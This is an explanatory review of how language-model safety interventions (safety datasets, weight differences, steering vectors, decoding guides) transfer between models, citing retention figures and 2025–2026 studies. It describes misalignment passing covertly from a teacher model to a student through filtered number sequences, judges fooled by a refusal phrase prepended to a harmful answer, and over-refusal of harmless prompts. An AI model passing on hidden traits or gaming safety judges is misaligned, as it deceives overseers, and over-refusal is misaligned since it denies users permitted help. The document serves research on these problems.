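# Portability of Language Model Safety Interventions: Data, Weights and Decoding Compared

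## What are the three kinds of safety intervention, and what does portability mean?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make such models safer in three main ways: training the model on chosen text, directly changing the numbers inside it (its weights), or influencing which words it produces as it generates text. Portability is how much of a safety intervention made for one model can be reused on another, how much effort that takes, and how well it works. It matters because developers often release new models in many sizes, and repeating the safety work for each one takes data, computing time and testing.

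### How a model arrives at a refusal

Models read and write tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. A model is a neural network, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, billions of them in a large model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. During pre-training, developers feed the network a vast amount of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then refines the resulting base model, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Post-training is largely responsible for both refusal, where the model declines to help with a request, and over-refusal, where it declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

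Suppose a user asks for instructions for building a pipe bomb. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay the same between requests.

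After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into next-token probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. If the only possible openings were "Sure", with a logit of 3, and "Sorry", with a logit of 2, "Sure" would have a probability of about 73%, and the model would probably answer the pipe-bomb question.

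Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced what happens in between. They studied 18 pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests most easily using what attention added to the residual stream, especially in early layers. The push towards refusal, measured as a rise in the logits of refusal-type tokens relative to compliance-type ones, came mostly from late MLPs. Post-training strengthened this MLP push in all 18 pairs and raised the median share coming from the final quarter of the layers from 23% to 64%. The base models already carried the information needed to detect harm, so post-training did not systematically make it easier to detect. In six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the push stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped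 at the start of the visible answer.

The measure depends on a chosen list of tokens, so it could miss a refusal phrased in unusual words. Still, comparisons with control word lists and direct interventions on the two parts support the account. If the account holds widely, a base model already encodes that the pipe-bomb question is harmful, and much of what a safety intervention does is connect that information to the first few words of the reply.

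### Where each kind of intervention acts

A data-level intervention changes the text that a model trains on. For example, it might add several thousand dangerous requests, each paired with a good refusal. Training on these pairs shifts the weights so that refusal tokens become more likely after such requests. When a user later asks the pipe-bomb question, the data affect the model's answer only through the weights.

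A weight-level intervention changes a model's weights or activations directly. One form is the weight difference, which is a model's weights after safety training minus its weights before, and which can be added to another model. Model editing makes a small, targeted update to a few weights, based on one or a few examples. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. It is usually the average activations on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. For the pipe-bomb question, a refusal vector might be added to the residual stream halfway through the layers, before the late MLPs add their outputs.

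Decoding-time interventions change how the model chooses the next token, without changing its weights or activations. Many use a guide model, a separate and usually smaller model whose predictions steer the main model. If the guide raises the logit of "Sorry" from 2 to 4 while the competing token stays at 3, the probability of "Sorry" rises from 27% to 73%.

Steering vectors are hard to classify because engineers usually apply them while the model is writing. The argument for grouping them with weight changes is partly algebraic. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the output of a linear step in the network as Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed offset, or bias. Steering adds a vector v with strength m, which gives Wh + b + mv. Replacing b with b + mv produces the same output, so adding a constant steering vector is equivalent to changing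 one of the model's stored parameters. This equivalence fails if the vector is added only at certain tokens, or only when a detector fires, because a stored bias applies every time.

Two further papers show that steering and weight edits are closely related but not equivalent. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) convert steering vectors into permanent edits of individual attention heads and MLP neurons, after which the model runs with no extra step. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare small changes to activations with small changes to weights and find that the two have nearly the same form. Steering before the MLP misses one term, which steering after the MLP can account for. The two methods still differ in what they can express. Fine-tuning an MLP's output weights changes only the MLP's contribution to the residual stream, whereas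 steering after the whole layer shifts that contribution and the rest of the stream together.

Many authors classify steering differently. Xu and colleagues themselves call it an inference-time intervention, meaning one applied when a model is used after training. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups it with changes to logits as an "in-decoding" method. For portability, though, what an intervention depends on matters more than when it is applied. A steering vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only relative to one network's activations, and in that respect it behaves like a weight change. A guide model's prediction for the word "Sorry", by contrast, does not depend on the internals of the network it guides.

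Prompting belongs to none of the three families. A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as a request to be helpful but avoid harmful content, that the operator places before the user's message. It changes what the model reads, but not its training, weights or decoding rule. Many studies use prompting as a baseline, including *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorts methods by input, internals and output. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat on portability because anyone can paste the same prompt into another model in seconds, so there is little reason to transfer a vector or dataset that does no better.

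### Four questions about portability

The source model is the one the intervention was made for, and the target model is the one that receives it. Asking whether an intervention "transfers" combines four questions: what is moved to the target, what access to the target is required, what work has to be redone, and how much of the effect remains. The first three have fairly stable answers for each family of interventions.

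| | Object that moves | Access to the target | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-level | Text | Permission to train it | The training run |
| Weight-level, including steering | Numbers tied to one network | Its weights or activations | Fitting the numbers to the new network, then choosing layers and strength |
| Decoding-time | Another model's predictions | Its logits at every step | Matching the two vocabularies and setting the guide's influence |
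| Prompting (baseline) | Text | The input box | Checking the wording |

In many cases, the requirements in the middle column rule out an intervention before any experiment starts. For example, a company that can access a model only through a text interface can use prompting and, if the provider sells a fine-tuning service, its own training data, but it cannot add a vector to the model's activations because it has no access to them.

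The right-hand column varies most for weight-level interventions. Two models fine-tuned from the same base have weight matrices of the same shape, so adding one model's weight difference to the other is simple arithmetic. The weights of unrelated models don't correspond in this way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction found in one model cannot be used directly in another because the activations can have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position stands for different things in each model. Someone first has to fit a map between the two spaces, for instance by running the same neutral sentences through both models and learning to predict one set of activations from the other.

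How much of the effect remains calls for a number, and the natural one is retention:

retention = effect of the moved intervention in the target / effect of the target's own intervention

In an invented example, a target model complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests. A steering vector built in the target itself lowers that to 20, a drop of 40 points. A vector moved from another model lowers it to 30, a drop of 30 points, so retention is 30/40, or 0.75. Without the vector built in the target, the experiment would show only that the moved vector helps, and retention could not be calculated.

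Sadeghi and Becker use this ratio for steering, but they compare both vectors at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. This prevents the moved vector from scoring higher just because it is applied more strongly. Across six source-target pairings and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, retention ranged from 0.44 to 0.93. Neither concept is refusal, so the range is only a rough guide to how much of its effect a safety vector would keep.

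The retention ratio is misleading when the target's own intervention barely works. Suppose that, on 100 prompts, the target's own vector reduces the number of harmful answers from 60 to 58, and the moved vector reduces it from 60 to 57. Retention is 3/2, or 1.5, even though both interventions did almost nothing. One more harmful answer under the moved vector would lower it to 1.0. A rate near 60% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, so both effects could be noise. The ratio is even more misleading if both interventions backfire. If the target's own vector raises the count to 62 and the moved one raises it to 64, the minus signs cancel and retention is 2. Evaluations therefore need to report the two raw effects and the starting rate alongside the ratio.

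Retention can also be misleading when scores are close to their maximum. Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes, which are directions for detecting a concept rather than changing it. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the target's above-chance accuracy score, but the target's own probes were close to perfect, and large differences in quality look small near the top of that scale. On a scale that doesn't compress those differences, the figure was 65–79%. Refusal rates close to 100% can distort retention in the same way.

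### How researchers score safety

Every effect in these ratios depends on how a person or program decides which replies count as safe. The simplest method is refusal matching: a program searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts anything else as compliance. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that this method counts an unusual refusal, such as "I think it's illegal to do so", or a row of hash signs as a successful attack, and that it misses replies that give partial help. Searching for dangerous words instead can produce worse errors. In an example from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a polite refusal scores 30 on a keyword harm scale because it contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0.

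Safety classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and developers also use them as filters in products. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses one, ShieldGemma, to score harm. To measure over-refusal, it uses XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, and reports the share that the model wrongly refuses. Another option is a model judge, a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions.

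The choice among these scorers can change the result. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran eight of them on the same 600 replies, and all eight agreed on only 55.5%. One was a crude keyword matcher, which must account for part of the disagreement; the closest pair of model judges agreed on 94.2%. Even so, the model rated safest depended on the scorer. Adding "I can't help with that" before an unchanged harmful answer flipped 19.9% of one judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Stricter instructions to the same judge cut that to 1.7%. An intervention that taught a model to apologise and then comply would look far better under the looser instructions.

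Broken output can also distort safety scores, which matters for portability because a vector or weight change from another network can damage the model that receives it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP* that a harm classifier counts gibberish, evasive and off-topic replies as safe, so they also measure coherence, directness, over-refusal and general knowledge. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns that if a score counts coherent harmful answers as a share of all answers, a model that becomes incoherent gets a lower score and looks safer. Conversely, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reports that safety judges may mark malformed text as unsafe even though the model has not complied with anything. In the comparison by Si and colleagues, one activation method reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 88% to zero, while a judge's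 rating of its general answers fell from 8.95 to 1. This suggests that the refusal matcher was counting broken output as compliance. Model editing can also leave a model incoherent.

The invented target from above shows how much retention can depend on the scoring method. Its own vector left 20 harmful answers and 80 refusals. Suppose a badly fitted vector from another model produces 50 replies of gibberish, 10 harmful answers and 40 refusals. If a classifier counts gibberish as safe, only 10 replies are harmful, so the effect is 50 points and retention is 1.25. Refusal matching counts all 60 replies that lack a refusal, the same number as before, so retention is zero. If the gibberish is dropped first, 10 of the remaining 50 answers are harmful, or 20%, and retention is 1.0 even though half of the model's replies are gibberish.

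*Compositional Unalignment* deals with this by scoring only replies that pass an automatic coherence check and reporting the share that pass. The check rejects very short replies, heavy repetition and text that drifts into other scripts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has its judge label gibberish separately from safe and harmful replies. Both methods can miss subtler damage, such as when a model still replies fluently but has become worse at arithmetic. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on standard tests and perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) after every intervention.

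## Does a safety dataset work on any model?

A safety dataset is a text file, so any model can train on it, whatever its size or architecture. But each model needs its own training run, and the result depends on the model, because training compares the text with what that model would have written.

### How training on safety data works

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request x with a good reply y, such as a refusal. At each position t in the reply, the software looks up the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then adds up the negative logarithms:

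L_SFT = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

This is the cross-entropy loss, and it is high when the model assigns the reply a low probability. An optimiser calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of examples. One pass through the dataset is an epoch.

The same safety dataset can change one model a lot and another hardly at all. In the pipe-bomb example, the model gave "Sorry" a probability of 27%. The loss on that token is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3, and the training step raises the logit of "Sorry" in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. For a model that already gives "Sorry" a probability of 95%, that factor is only 0.05.

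Preference optimisation uses two replies to each request, a chosen one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l). The common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, write as

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole reply, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

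The model can lower this loss by learning any difference between the chosen and rejected replies. If every chosen reply is polished and every rejected one is clumsy, it can learn to write polished replies without becoming any safer.

### The same text on models of different sizes

The widest test across model sizes is now dated. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried to make five models less toxic. The models had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were all pre-trained on the same text. One method was domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which continues training on non-toxic text with the ordinary next-token loss. For this text, they used about 150,000 web documents drawn from the least toxic 2% of a large collection. Gehman and colleagues had already tested DAPT against decoding methods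 in 2020.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model write 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The researchers took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these scores across all prompts.

| Model size | Before training | After shared web text | After the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
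| 126 million | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 357 million | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 530 billion | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The shared text reduced toxicity in every model, but the reduction shrank from 0.12 in the smallest to 0.07 in the largest. Part of that gap may come from the training settings, since the largest model trained at half the learning rate of the others. But the reduction was already shrinking with size among the four smaller models, which all used the same rate. Toxicity scores from human raters showed a similar pattern on a sample of 300 prompts, falling by 0.06 for the smallest model and 0.02 for the largest.

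The last column comes from an alternative in which each model writes its own training text. The model generates 100,000 documents without a prompt. The software keeps the least toxic quarter and cuts each document in half, and the model writes four new continuations for each opening half. Perspective API then scores these 100,000 continuations, and the least toxic 50,000 become the training set.

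Self-written text worked better than web text at every model size, with a third as many documents. If we treat the shared web text as the transferred intervention and the self-written text as the target's own, retention was between 0.64 and 0.71 for all five models. Both kinds of data became less effective on larger models, but the web text kept roughly two-thirds of the effect of the self-written text. The scores have only two decimal places, so small differences between these ratios mean little.

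Larger models seem to need more training for the same effect. Doubling the self-written text for the 530-billion-parameter model lowered its toxicity from 0.46 to 0.45. Training for five epochs instead of three lowered it to 0.44, but average accuracy on nine standard tasks was then 5.8 points below the original model's, compared with 2.0 points below after three epochs.

Wang, Ping and colleagues suggest that self-written text works well because it resembles what the model would produce anyway. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.98 on its own text and 7.93 on the web documents, meaning it predicted its own text better. Training on self-written text shifts probability among sentences that the model is likely to write.

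The study's closest thing to a direct test of portability was training one model on text from another. A 126-million-parameter model reached a toxicity of 0.41 when trained on text from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.39 when trained on its own text. Toxicity fell by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, so retention was about 0.88. The larger model's text also harmed the small model's general predictions less than the small model's own text did. However, the test covered only one pair of models with the same pre-training data, and avoiding toxic language is simpler than deciding which requests to refuse.

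### Should the replies come from the target model?

In a broader test, Wang, Chen and colleagues used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the replies. The table shows the percentage of answers to 100 harmful test requests that GPT-4o gave the highest harm score.

| Target model | Human-labelled pairs, the same for all | GPT-4o's reply chosen, target's own rejected | Both replies from the target |
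|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22% | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4% | 30% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25% | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 35% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 66% | 29% |

After training on the same preference pairs, the six models ranged from 4% to 41%. That spread is too wide to be sampling noise, but Wang, Chen and colleagues report no rates from before the training, so some models may have started out safer. Without those earlier rates, it is also impossible to calculate retention.

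Every model had its lowest harmful-answer rate when trained on pairs in which it had written both replies and an automatic scorer had picked the better and the worse one. Using GPT-4o's replies as the good examples gave far worse results, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. During that training, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the chosen replies from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The models probably learned the shortcut described earlier, which was to tell GPT-4o's writing from their own. It is unclear which features of the writing they relied on. In a similar dataset of mixed origin, equalising the length, formatting or relevance of the two replies left the harmful-answer rate between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% without these controls.

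The human-labelled pairs beat the GPT-4o mixture on all six targets, even though other models had written both replies in each pair. Text from other models may therefore not be the main problem in itself. Pairs seem to transfer better when both replies come from other models than when one does and the other comes from the target.

The advantage of self-written pairs holds for the judge's measure of harm, but not for the rate of recognisable refusals. When scored by refusal matching, replies pooled from 11 models did better than the target's own in five of the six cases and tied in the sixth. The two measures can differ widely. After training on the human-labelled pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 complied with 90% of the requests according to refusal matching, but the judge found only 4% of its answers seriously harmful, so many of its replies must have been neither standard refusals nor dangerous answers.

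*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how one dataset can produce both safety and over-refusal. The study aimed to make the open model Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. The model was given an added instruction to refuse and wrote its own refusals, which the WildGuard classifier then checked. After one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of about 40,000 prompts had no acceptable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.

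Training on these refusals raised the refusal rate on political manipulation from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three broader tests of harmful requests, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training data were about politics. But the model also refused far more of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5 (2%) to 185 (74%).

To limit this, the researchers added harmless requests with helpful answers. For these they replaced cross-entropy with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

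KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) = Σ_i p_0(i) log[p_0(i) / p_θ(i)]

Here p_0(i) and p_θ(i) are the probabilities that the original model and the model being trained give to token i. The penalty is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

They then compared two sources for the helpful answers. Over-refusal was 15.20% with answers from SafeChain, an existing public dataset, and 5.20% with Qwen3-8B's own answers to nearly the same prompts. In a parallel comparison with a different set of refusals, it fell from 25.20% to 4.40%. The self-written answers had also passed a WildGuard check that the SafeChain answers had not, so the improvement could come from the checking as well as the source. Repeating other runs with a new random seed changed XSTest over-refusal by up to 8 points, so the first drop, of 10 points, is not much larger than chance variation, while the second, of 20.8 points, is well beyond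 it. In both comparisons, unsafe answers became slightly more common.

Self-written answers may help here for a reason specific to the KL penalty, which uses an answer only to compare the model's old and new predictions and does not train the model to copy it. When the model wrote the answer itself, the penalty compares those predictions on text similar to the replies the model is likely to give later.

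Boundary pairs address over-refusal more directly. Each pair contains a harmless and a harmful request on the same subject. For example, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests reduced over-refusal on held-out harmless requests of this kind from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of their harmful counterparts fell less, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

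López-Ávila and colleagues repeated part of the work on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Under one recipe, Qwen3-8B refused 83.4% of requests for political manipulation and the DeepSeek model refused 56.0%. Under another, the rates were 79.5% and 79.2%. Adding boundary data cut refusals of harmless requests near the boundary by about 50 percentage points in both models, from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to a still high 28.7% in the DeepSeek model.

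These results suggest that the requests, the labels for which ones to refuse, and the tests on both sides of the refusal boundary can be reused unchanged across models, while the replies are worth regenerating with each target model where practical. Regenerating them adds a round of text generation and filtering for each new model, and it works only if that model can already write acceptable refusals when instructed to. Reusing the old replies takes less work and still provides much of the benefit, but the developer has to measure harmful answers and over-refusal again on every model.

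### Hidden traits in unrelated text

The origin of training text can matter even when its content is harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data are unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

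Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems also gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

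Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

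Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher in general, even if the inputs are only numbers. If the student starts from other weights, the difference in outputs reflects everything that separates the two networks, and the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction compared with a neutral instruction, much as a steering vector would. As the student trained on numbers the teacher generated, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction.

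Two interventions indicate that the direction causes the effect. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher as the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for cats. The student did pick up the preference when they added the direction to a teacher that had no instruction. Removing the corresponding direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the trait but not all of it, so the direction explains only part of the effect.

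On this account, the vector has some effects that any reader would recognise, such as more talk about cats, and others that are specific to one network, such as slight changes in how often it produces certain numbers. Filtering removes only the first kind. A copy of the same network can best reproduce the second kind by acquiring the vector, which also makes it talk more about cats. An unrelated network has no such link between numbers and cats. Consistent with this, OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

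The self-written refusals for Qwen3-8B have a similar structure, because the model wrote them under an instruction to refuse and was then trained on them without that instruction. Training may therefore have taught the model a general tendency to refuse along with the lesson about politics, which would help explain the 74% over-refusal. This is conjecture, and ordinary imitation of 40,000 refusals might have had the same effect.

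The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. The original paper, by Cloud and colleagues, found no reliable transfer between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected transfer between unrelated models too, but it was much weaker. The study used variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, and the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had the same starting weights but a different order of pre-training data, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When both the starting weights and the data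 order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that traits can pass between models with different bases, but only weakly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern for skills. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved letter counting by 16.8 to 32.5 points, depending on the set-up, in a student with the same base model. But a Nemotron student trained on such answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

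Ordinary prose is a partial exception. Preferences have passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions, but Feng and colleagues report that people and model judges can often spot traces of the preference in those answers. Where such traces remain, the text still has some meaning that any model can learn from.

Whether a trait transfers depends on the training method as well as the pairing of models. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student answered "cat" 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% after training a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix in only one direction. Tang and colleagues observed that full fine-tuning can also transmit traits in Pythia-160M, contrary to what Blank and colleagues had concluded, and Feng and colleagues found that it mainly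 needs far more data. Adapters are also a common way to train safety with little compute, and López-Ávila and colleagues used them throughout.

This complicates the case for training on text that resembles the target model's own output. A developer might ask an older, fine-tuned version of a model to write safety data for a new version built on the same base. The replies would suit the new model well, but any unwanted trait of the older version would also be most likely to transfer this way, and inspecting the text might not reveal it. Data from an unrelated model carry less of this risk. Either way, the developer needs a record of which model wrote the data and under what instructions.

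## Can a safety change to the weights be moved?

Training on safety data changes a model's weights, and a developer can save that change as a file and add it to another model without a second training run. This works best between closely related models, such as two fine-tuned from the same base. Between distantly related models, adding the change can alter the wrong behaviour or break the model. Model editing, which adjusts a few weights using a single example, needs even less training, but in the main tests of it, researchers repeat the edit on each model instead of moving it from one to another.

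### Adding one model's change to another

If safety training changes the source model's weights from θ_A to θ_A′, the weight difference is

Δ = θ_A′ − θ_A

and moving it to a target model with weights θ_B means computing

θ_B′ = θ_B + γΔ

where γ is a number that sets the strength.

A toy network calculates a refusal score from two units, one active when a request is harmful and the other when it is about food. Before safety training, the source model's weights on the harm and food units are (1.0, 0.2). Afterwards they are (3.0, 0.2), so the change, Δ, is (2.0, 0). The target model started from the same base and then trained on mathematics, which left it with weights of (0.8, 0.3). Adding Δ at full strength gives (2.8, 0.3). If the pipe-bomb question activates only the harm unit, with an activation of 1, the target's refusal score for it rises from 0.8 to 2.8.

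Now suppose an unrelated target model learned the same two units in the opposite order, so its weights are (0.3, 0.8) and the first weight belongs to the food unit. The shapes match, so the software adds Δ without an error and produces (2.3, 0.8). The refusal score for the pipe-bomb question stays at 0.8, so the model is no safer, and the score for a question about soup rises from 0.3 to 2.3, so the model is more likely to refuse it.

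Moving a weight change between two models requires weights of the same shape, but matching shapes are not sufficient. The order of units in a network is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. Nothing ensures that two networks trained from different random weights will end up with the same order. Two models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to give the units new roles.

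### Moving a change between versions

Developers often release a new version of a model with the same architecture and different weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the new version can reuse the post-training of an earlier one. They subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama 3.0, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from those of its post-trained "Instruct" version, and added the difference to the base version of Llama 3.1. The table compares the result with Llama 3.1's own Instruct version. The scores are percentages, and the last column applies the retention formula to them.

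| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With Llama 3.0's difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 1.06 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 0.78 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 0.34 |
| School science (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 1.14 |
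| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −0.28 |

Adding the weight difference to a base model made it follow instructions as well as the official version. This improved competition mathematics much less and slightly reduced general knowledge.

The weak mathematics result probably reflects the source's training more than a failed transfer. Llama 3.0 Instruct scores only 28.8 on MATH, close to the 29.9 that Llama 3.1 reached with the Llama 3.0 weight difference added. In the opposite direction, adding Llama 3.1's difference raised the Llama 3.0 base from 17.3 to 44.7, far above Llama 3.0 Instruct's 28.8. A weight difference seems to carry over both the strengths and the gaps of the training that produced it. A difference from older safety training would presumably bring that training's gaps to the new model.

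None of the six tests measures refusal. The moved difference probably carries some of it, but Lin and colleagues did not check how much.

They also tested how far apart two versions can be for a transfer to work, using five checkpoints (saved copies) from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight differences to the other checkpoints. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own. Adding the difference from a checkpoint 6,000 training steps earlier instead raised its score to 77.1%. The difference from the end of the previous training stage raised it to 70.3%, about half of the gain from its own fine-tuning. Differences from two checkpoints much earlier in that stage lowered it to 17.3% and 19.6%.

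All five checkpoints share an ancestor, so shared ancestry alone is not enough for a transfer to work. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if every set of weights on the straight line between them also performs well. A weight difference learned on one of these models is likely to help the other. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, a model's weights can change so much that the property no longer holds.

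A developer cannot tell from the version number whether two releases are close enough for a safety change to transfer between them. Testing the combined model takes few resources, but the test has to include ordinary tasks as well as harmful requests, because a collapsed model can look safe on harmful requests alone.

### Reordering a difference to fit a new release

If the units of two models play similar roles but in a different order, a developer can reorder the entries of the difference Δ to match the target before adding it. In the toy example, swapping the two entries turns (2.0, 0) into (0, 2.0). Adding that to the unrelated target gives (0.3, 2.8), which strengthens the harm unit as intended.

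Researchers call this kind of matching re-basin, because it moves one model into the same low-loss region, or basin, as another. For a simple layer with weights W_ℓ and biases b_ℓ, a permutation matrix P reorders the units as follows:

W_ℓ′ = P W_ℓ, b_ℓ′ = P b_ℓ, W_{ℓ+1}′ = W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ

The last term reorders the next layer's inputs to match, so the network still computes the same function. An algorithm then searches for the permutations that make one model's weights as similar as possible to the other's.

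Transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, are harder to reorder because each attention component contains several heads that work in parallel. If an algorithm treats all the heads as one block, it can mix units from different heads, and the reordered network no longer computes what the original did. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* with a method named TransFusion. It first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same when rows or columns are reordered. It then reorders units only within each pair of heads. With the resulting rearrangement π, the new release's weights become θ_B + π(Δ).

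TransFusion needs no training examples or training steps, which helps if the original fine-tuning data are private or lost. But it requires two models of the same architecture, so it cannot move a weight difference from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It also assumes the two networks have learned roughly the same units. If one model spreads the detection of harm over many units and the other concentrates it in a few, no reordering of units will match them. Rinaldi and colleagues designed the method to transfer skills on visual and text tasks, so using it for safety is an extrapolation.

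### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

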